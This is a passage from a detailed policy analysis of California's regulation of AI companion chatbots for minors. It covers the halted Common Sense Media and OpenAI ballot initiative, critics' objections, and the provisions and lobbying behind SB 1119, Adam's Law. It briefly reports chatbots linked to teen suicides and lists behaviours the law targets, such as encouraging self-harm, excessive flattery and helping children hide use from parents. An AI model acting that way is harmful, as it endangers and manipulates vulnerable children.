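Common Sense Media's announcement made parts of the act sound stronger than they were. The group promised that the act would prevent AI systems from "simulating romantic relationships" with minors. The filed text covered a simulated romance only if it involved sexually explicit content, included telling the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real-world relationships. The ban on child-targeted advertising covered only ads based on a child's activity across different companies' services, so an ad based on what a child had just told the chatbot might have been legal. The act guaranteed parents a way to block children under 13, but not teenagers, although the same announcement called companions unsafe for anyone under 18.

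Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties. The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false reports, compared with $25,000 under AB 1064. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* identified the loss of the private right of action as the main change in enforcement from Steyer's original. Families could still sue over SB 243's duties, and a child harmed by a chatbot could seek damages under other state laws.

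### A statute, not a constitutional amendment

The filed text of the merged measure amended the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary state law. CalMatters incorrectly reported that the measure would amend the California Constitution. The official title, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, calls the measure an "initiative statute", and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a "proposed statutory initiative".

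As a statute, the measure needed 546,651 signatures, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. CalMatters' story gives 874,641, which is 8% of those votes, the requirement for a constitutional amendment. The story carries a correction about the number, but a republished copy, CalMatters' *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026), gives 546,651, so the correction seems to have replaced the right figure with the wrong one.

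Padilla welcomed the merger as "an important milestone", but said the legislature and governor should handle the issue through a public process. He made the same mistake of thinking the rules would go in the constitution, and warned that this would make them too hard to revise. His worry was still reasonable, because the act allowed amendments only by a two-thirds vote of each house and only if they were "consistent with and further the purposes" of the act.

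AB 1064 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, so the two-thirds requirement alone would not have stopped a popular child safety bill. The second condition could have been a bigger obstacle. If legislators had later tried to let parents sue over the act's new duties, for example, a company could have argued in court that this contradicted the act, which let only the attorney general enforce them.

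### The critics' case

Several of Steyer's former allies opposed the deal. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), one of the groups that had lobbied with Common Sense Media for strong laws. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that Bennett said the first "alarm bell" was that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. On February 4, Bennett and seven other advocates sent their objections to the chairs of four legislative committees. One signer worked for Children Now, which Steyer had started decades earlier, and another led Tech Oversight California.

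Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) began with the act's definition of "severe harm", which covered only serious physical injury resulting from self-harm, a suicide or suicide attempt, or violent threats. If a chatbot left a child deeply depressed but physically unhurt, a company's risk assessment could have ignored it. Bennett and colleagues went too far in saying that the protections applied only to severe harms, since the act dealt separately with eating disorders, explicit content and manipulation. But the duties to assess risks, reduce them and alert parents all depended on the narrow definition.

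Their objections about liability were also strong. The act provided no punitive damages, even against a company that acted recklessly. It also prevented anyone from challenging a violation of the new duties as an unfair business practice under existing state law. One clause preserved lawsuits for actual harm, but only for a child or parent suing individually and "not as a class representative or member of a class". Bennett and colleagues feared that this would end class actions over AI's harms to children. The clause did not explicitly ban them, but a company's lawyers could have argued that it had that effect.

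They also objected that the full audit reports would be confidential. The act provided for public summaries but did not make clear whether a summary could name a company whose product had failed. SB 243 exempts smart speakers and voice assistants only if they do not sustain a relationship or provoke emotional responses, while the merged act exempted them from its new duties without that condition. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that this could let devices marketed to children escape those duties.

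Other parts of the letter do not match the text of the act. Bennett and colleagues wrote that a company would have to alert parents only when it was certain a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the act required an alert when there was a "material risk". They criticized an exemption for video games that was already in SB 243. They also thought OpenAI's nonprofit status probably exempted it from the privacy rules, although California and Delaware had by then agreed to let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company.

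On March 18 a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". The signers noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, and argued that a company with that record should not get to write the rules.

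Steyer replied that Common Sense Media had written the provisions. It is unclear which side drafted which ones, but several required things similar to what OpenAI was already doing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the parental controls OpenAI announced after Adam Raine's family sued included linked accounts, alerts when a teenager was in acute distress and a way to disable memory. OpenAI would have had to change little to comply with those parts. Steyer's original measure would have given families broad rights to sue, so he probably accepted the limits on lawsuits in return for OpenAI's support.

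### Why the two sides made a deal

Steyer defended the deal as strategic. He told reporters he would use any route, or combination of routes, that would put child safety rules into law, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports. He also said he preferred a quick bill, which would save the cost of a ballot campaign. Merging the measures removed the risk that OpenAI's would cancel his, and it brought in money. Steyer's supporters had announced an initial $1 million in October. OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the joint measure, according to *OpenAI backs child safety group's AI ballot fight*.

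Bennett found the strategy puzzling. Advocates usually propose something very strong, he said, and then use it to bargain with the legislature. Steyer had made such a proposal in October, but by January he had already made large concessions to OpenAI. The deal made sense if he expected to lose a ballot fight, but it left him in a weaker position to negotiate with legislators, who had passed AB 1064 by wide margins four months earlier.

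The two organizations had worked together before, on AI guidelines and educational materials, though OpenAI's lobbyists had since opposed AB 1064. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, openly acknowledged that the company gained from Common Sense Media's credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers. He said that trust was essential to the "societal license" an AI company needs to operate. He also hoped the act would become a model for other states and perhaps for Congress. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media. Bennett thought the two-thirds rule attracted OpenAI because it would protect the company from stricter laws later.

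### How the measure ended

On February 5, the day after Bennett's letter, Common Sense Media still said the measure would become the country's strongest youth AI law, "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature". On February 10, the state cleared it for signature gathering. Common Sense Media met with opposing groups that month, and the backers then put the measure on hold to negotiate with the legislature, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, which cites the San Francisco Standard. They had not formally withdrawn it by March 18, when the coalition wrote to OpenAI.

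The criticism probably contributed to the decision, since the hold followed a meeting with the critics, but Steyer had also said he preferred a bill. The hold soon became hard to reverse, because state officials had recommended that campaigns submit their signatures by April 17 to leave time for checking a random sample. OpenAI continued to promote the act abroad. According to notes of an April meeting from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety program, the company was still working with Common Sense Media to develop the act.

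OpenAI also funded a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety groups to endorse policies similar to the act's. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that the coalition's outreach did not disclose that OpenAI was its main funder. Some of the people it recruited felt deceived when they found out, and one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Two groups withdrew. Futurism called the coalition a "front group" founded by OpenAI's lawyers. The secrecy undercut Lehane's argument that OpenAI had joined Steyer to build trust.

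It is hard to tell how much pressure the initiative put on the legislature. California lets an initiative's backers withdraw it before the election, so they can offer to do so in exchange for a bill. This one never qualified for the ballot, so legislators had less to fear from it. They had other reasons to act, since they had already passed AB 1064 and Newsom had promised to work on a replacement. Padilla had announced his stronger rules in December, a month before the merger, in response to OpenAI's first measure.

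The initiative more clearly influenced the content of the new bills. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that both SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, and a parallel bill, AB 2023, were meant to build on the initiative's framework. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee and was an author of AB 2023, had little reason to exaggerate the influence of a measure that would have bypassed the legislature.

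## Adam's Law and the campaign since

Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate, while Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, another Assembly Democrat, carried the parallel AB 2023. The two bills adopted the halted initiative's provisions on age assurance, risk assessments, crisis protocols, parental controls, limits on advertising and outside audits.

They also addressed some criticisms of the initiative. The initiative had defined "severe harm" as physical injury, while SB 1119 also included severe psychological harm and let families sue over the new duties. CITED, whose director had led the criticism of Steyer's deal with OpenAI, supported the bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed it in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), but by July was offering to support it if legislators strengthened it.

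### Steyer as a supporter

Common Sense Media supported SB 1119 but did not sponsor it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), calls the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that Padilla put it forward without an outside group. Steyer had less formal control over this bill than over AB 1064 or the initiative.

Steyer endorsed the legislation in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (March 26, 2026) and promised to "work to get it across the finish line". He also said that children were using AI companions with "no safety standards, no accountability, and no recourse". That was no longer true, because SB 243 had taken effect in January and allowed injured people to sue.

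When AB 2023 passed the Assembly in late May, Steyer praised both bills for targeting the design of chatbots. He said they would force companies to prove through independent audits that their products are safe, because companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework". In the same statement, he thanked the coalition that had "built these protections in the open" (Common Sense Media, *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children*, 2026). Several members of that coalition had objected in February that he negotiated the initiative in private.

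Legislators needed only one of the bills. The Senate shelved AB 2023 on August 30 at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023*, and SB 1119 won final passage the next day. The votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. *A Victory for Children* also quotes Adam Raine's parents, who called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on September 10.

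### What the signed law requires

The signed text in CalMatters' legislative database, Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so general assistants can qualify. Suppose the fourteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT about fractions and then about a quarrel with her mother opens it in September 2027.

OpenAI must first determine her age, normally from an age-bracket signal sent by her device's operating system or app store. Because she is under 18, the company must then apply default settings that only a parent can change. ChatGPT can't use her past conversations in new ones, with exceptions for safety and for preferences such as educational settings. It can't send her push notifications. A session ends after one hour, and she gets two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots, whether she talks about fractions or her mother.

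If no parent has linked an account to hers, nobody can loosen these limits. A linked parent can adjust each limit, or block her access entirely until she turns 16. Once she is 16, a company may leave memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its other safeguards.

If a child writes about suicide, ChatGPT must refer her to a crisis service. If OpenAI determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent, connect her directly to a crisis line, or both. The crisis line alone is enough at this stage, although Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents. OpenAI must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations.

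The company must then keep the relevant chats for at least three years, so families who sue will be more likely to have the kind of evidence the Raines have. A company that notifies a parent earlier must start preserving chats at that point, but one that offers only the crisis line apparently doesn't have to, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to prefer the crisis line.

The law also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

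- encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others;
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless it is a federally regulated medical device;
- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
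- using excessive flattery, discouraging breaks or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going;
- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult, or helping to hide use from parents.

The romance clause does what Common Sense Media had promised in January, when the initiative's text covered only some simulated romances. The sexual content clause covers "obscene matter", a legal category that excludes much sexually explicit writing, although Padilla's office described the clause as covering "sexually explicit material".

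Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must do its own assessment of the chatbot's risks to children and reasonably reduce them. It also can't sell children's data or use personal information from their chats to target advertising. It may show a fourteen-year-old an advertisement for running shoes if she has just said she wants some, as long as it doesn't use that information to profile her.

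Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. AB 1064's maximum was $25,000 per violation, but the new penalties could add up faster because they apply to each affected child. A single negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company $500 million.

Adam's Law lets families sue only if a child suffers actual harm from a violation of the rules on crisis support, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or forbidden outputs. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue under the law over a poor risk assessment, a failed age check or the sale of a child's data. The law doesn't affect claims under most other laws.

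The main duties begin on July 1, 2027. By January 1, 2028, the attorney general must open a channel for public complaints, and companies must test whether children and parents can find the safety features. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by January 1, 2029.

The timetable seems to contain a mistake. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, such as the break reminders. The deletion has no delayed effective date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties do. Unless another law fills the gap, California will require less of operators during those six months than it did in 2026.

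### From "foreseeably capable" to "reasonable measures"

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Merged initiative (halted) | Adam's Law (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | No companion for minors unless it is not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Reasonable measures against some harms | Reasonable measures against a longer list of harms |
| Age assurance | From 2027, reasonably determine that a user is not a child | Estimate ages, with protective settings when unsure | Determine every user's age, or protect everyone as a child |
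| Parental controls | None | Time limits, memory switch, blocking guaranteed under 13 | Strict defaults that parents can change, blocking guaranteed under 16 |
| Outside audits | None | Required, full reports confidential | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Lawsuits by families | Actual harm, with punitive damages | Only over SB 243's original duties | Actual harm from certain violations, no punitive damages |

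AB 1064 would have regulated the product itself, while Adam's Law mostly regulates the company's conduct. For example, a chatbot might encourage disordered eating in three of every 10,000 long test conversations. On a strict reading, AB 1064 would have kept that chatbot from minors, but Adam's Law allows the company to offer it to them if its precautions are reasonable. A child harmed by such a conversation would have to show that the precautions fell short and that this caused the harm.

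The newer test suits language models better and addresses Newsom's objection about a total ban. But like the initiative, it drops Steyer's demand for proof of safety before release. A risk assessment is required before release, but no regulator has to approve it.

The audits are useful, but they also fall short of the proof of safety that Steyer described in May. An auditor reports on whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how it tested its safeguards. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers Replika and Nomi, two of the three companions that Common Sense Media rated an unacceptable risk in 2025.

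### The final negotiations

OpenAI helped shape the bill, as it had the initiative. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors, according to Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026). A source told Forlini that the talks "occasionally got heightened". OpenAI said its role was to explain how current models work, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

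The bill changed a great deal between July and the signing. The July version would have required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any covered harm, and to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. It would also have required annual audits, sent the full reports to the attorney general, and let qualified researchers study anonymized audit data. Under the signed law, the attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report only "for cause". The law also omits the provision giving researchers access to audit data.

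Other changes made the bill stricter. The July text restricted push notifications only at certain hours, while the law requires them to be off by default. The law's clauses on romantic interest and emotional reliance don't appear in the committee's July summary.

The last round of amendments, on Friday, August 28, made the most important cuts. It removed punitive damages and the general duty on companies to ensure that a companion posed no "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. That duty was the closest thing left to AB 1064's test, since it applied to the product itself.

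Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that Altman tried to speak with the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and no public evidence links Altman to a particular amendment.

OpenAI's interest is easiest to see in the bill's treatment of memory. On the day of the final amendments, O'Leary argued in OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), that memory helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns and teach better over time. She credited the bill's authors with preserving "responsible uses of memory". The special rule for 16- and 17-year-olds preserves such uses, but OpenAI did not get the same rule for younger teens.

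A chatbot that retains what a child said in despair last week may detect that the child is getting worse, but memory also makes it more convincing as a friend. O'Leary also wrote that nearly nine in ten teens who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That doesn't rule out many of the same teens also using it for comfort.

Anthropic got a different concession, a partial exemption for companies that bar users under 18. Such a company is exempt from the bill's risk assessments, default settings, content rules and audits, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can penalize it if it fails. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow minors, which overstates the exemption.

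The exemption makes sense, since rules for child users have little purpose on a service that has none. It also rewards companies for keeping minors out, as Steyer asked companion makers to do. Character.AI could probably use it too, if its ban on minors covers all its companions. The exemption's weakness is that if a fifteen-year-old got past the age check, her family apparently couldn't sue the company under Adam's Law, because the rules that support such a lawsuit wouldn't apply to it.

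### Objections from both sides

Several groups thought the bill was too weak even before the August cuts. Children Now and the advocacy group Encode supported it but asked for a stronger version, and Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy made their support conditional on changes.

Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures against simulated romance with minors rather than banning it. A flat ban would be easier for parents to understand and for prosecutors to enforce, since one transcript could prove a violation. Under Adam's Law, proving a violation also requires examining the company's training, filters and testing. The argument against a ban is that a model may produce a romantic line despite good precautions, for instance when a student asks for help rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet*. Legislators could have banned products designed for romance with minors and required reasonable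 measures against accidental lapses, but the signed law requires only reasonable measures in both cases.

The industry objected mostly to the bill's cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, calling its duties too prescriptive and burdensome. In its April letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition still called the bill a step in the right direction. It preferred the legislature, "where all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", to the ballot initiatives. The American Innovators Network said startups would bear disproportionate costs, and TechNet objected to overlap with SB 243.

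The final text addressed many of these complaints. It removed the overlapping parts of SB 243, delayed audits for smaller companies, and let a company use one assessment for several similar chatbots or reuse work done for another law. A startup must still build parental controls, crisis support and an age check. Those costs are harder to avoid because a small company's chatbot can hurt a child as badly as a large one's.

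### Sorting every user by age

A law that protects only children requires companies to classify adults as well. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. The second choice avoids age checks but is hardly practical for a general assistant, because an adult would face the one-hour and two-hour limits until the company actually knew that he was not a child.

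Padilla's office calls the age-bracket signal "privacy protective", and it reveals less than a passport scan would. The chatbot company learns an age range without needing a name or date of birth. But the signal can't always identify the person typing, such as when a child borrows a parent's tablet. State law also ties the request for a signal to downloading and launching an application, so it may not work for a chatbot that people open in a web browser. A company without a usable signal must rely on an age determination under a separate state law.

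OpenAI already estimates ages itself. It automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens, launched on August 18, if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Any such system will put some adults in the teen version and miss some teenagers. Making it more accurate usually means collecting more information about everyone, including adults. Steyer's side can fairly answer that asking users for their age has failed, since nine-year-olds are using services meant for ages 13 and up. The signal looks like a reasonable compromise where it works, but in harder cases the effect on privacy depends on the fallback method.

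### Beyond the chatbot law

OpenAI's support for Adam's Law was a reversal. In 2025 Chris Lehane had written favorably of a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed such laws. A broad moratorium could have blocked Adam's Law, and Steyer had campaigned against one. By August 2026 O'Leary was predicting that the law would "set the standard for AI youth safety". Padilla also wanted it to become a national blueprint, and accused Washington of "catering to their tech oligarchs". OpenAI could benefit if other states copied the law, because it would face similar rules across the states and had helped to write them.

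Adam's Law was one of 13 online child safety bills that Newsom signed that day. Another imposed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

Common Sense Media had a larger formal role in AB 1709, a social media law it co-sponsored. The law requires platforms to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16, or to keep those users off entirely. In a statement on its passage, Steyer said that companies had engineered their products to hook children and that their own researchers had proved it worked (Common Sense Media, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto, arguing that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a social media ban for those under 16.

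Newsom signed AB 1709, although he had vetoed AB 1064 over a similar worry about a total ban. One difference is that a company can be sure it has switched off autoplay, but not that it has stopped a chatbot from giving harmful replies.
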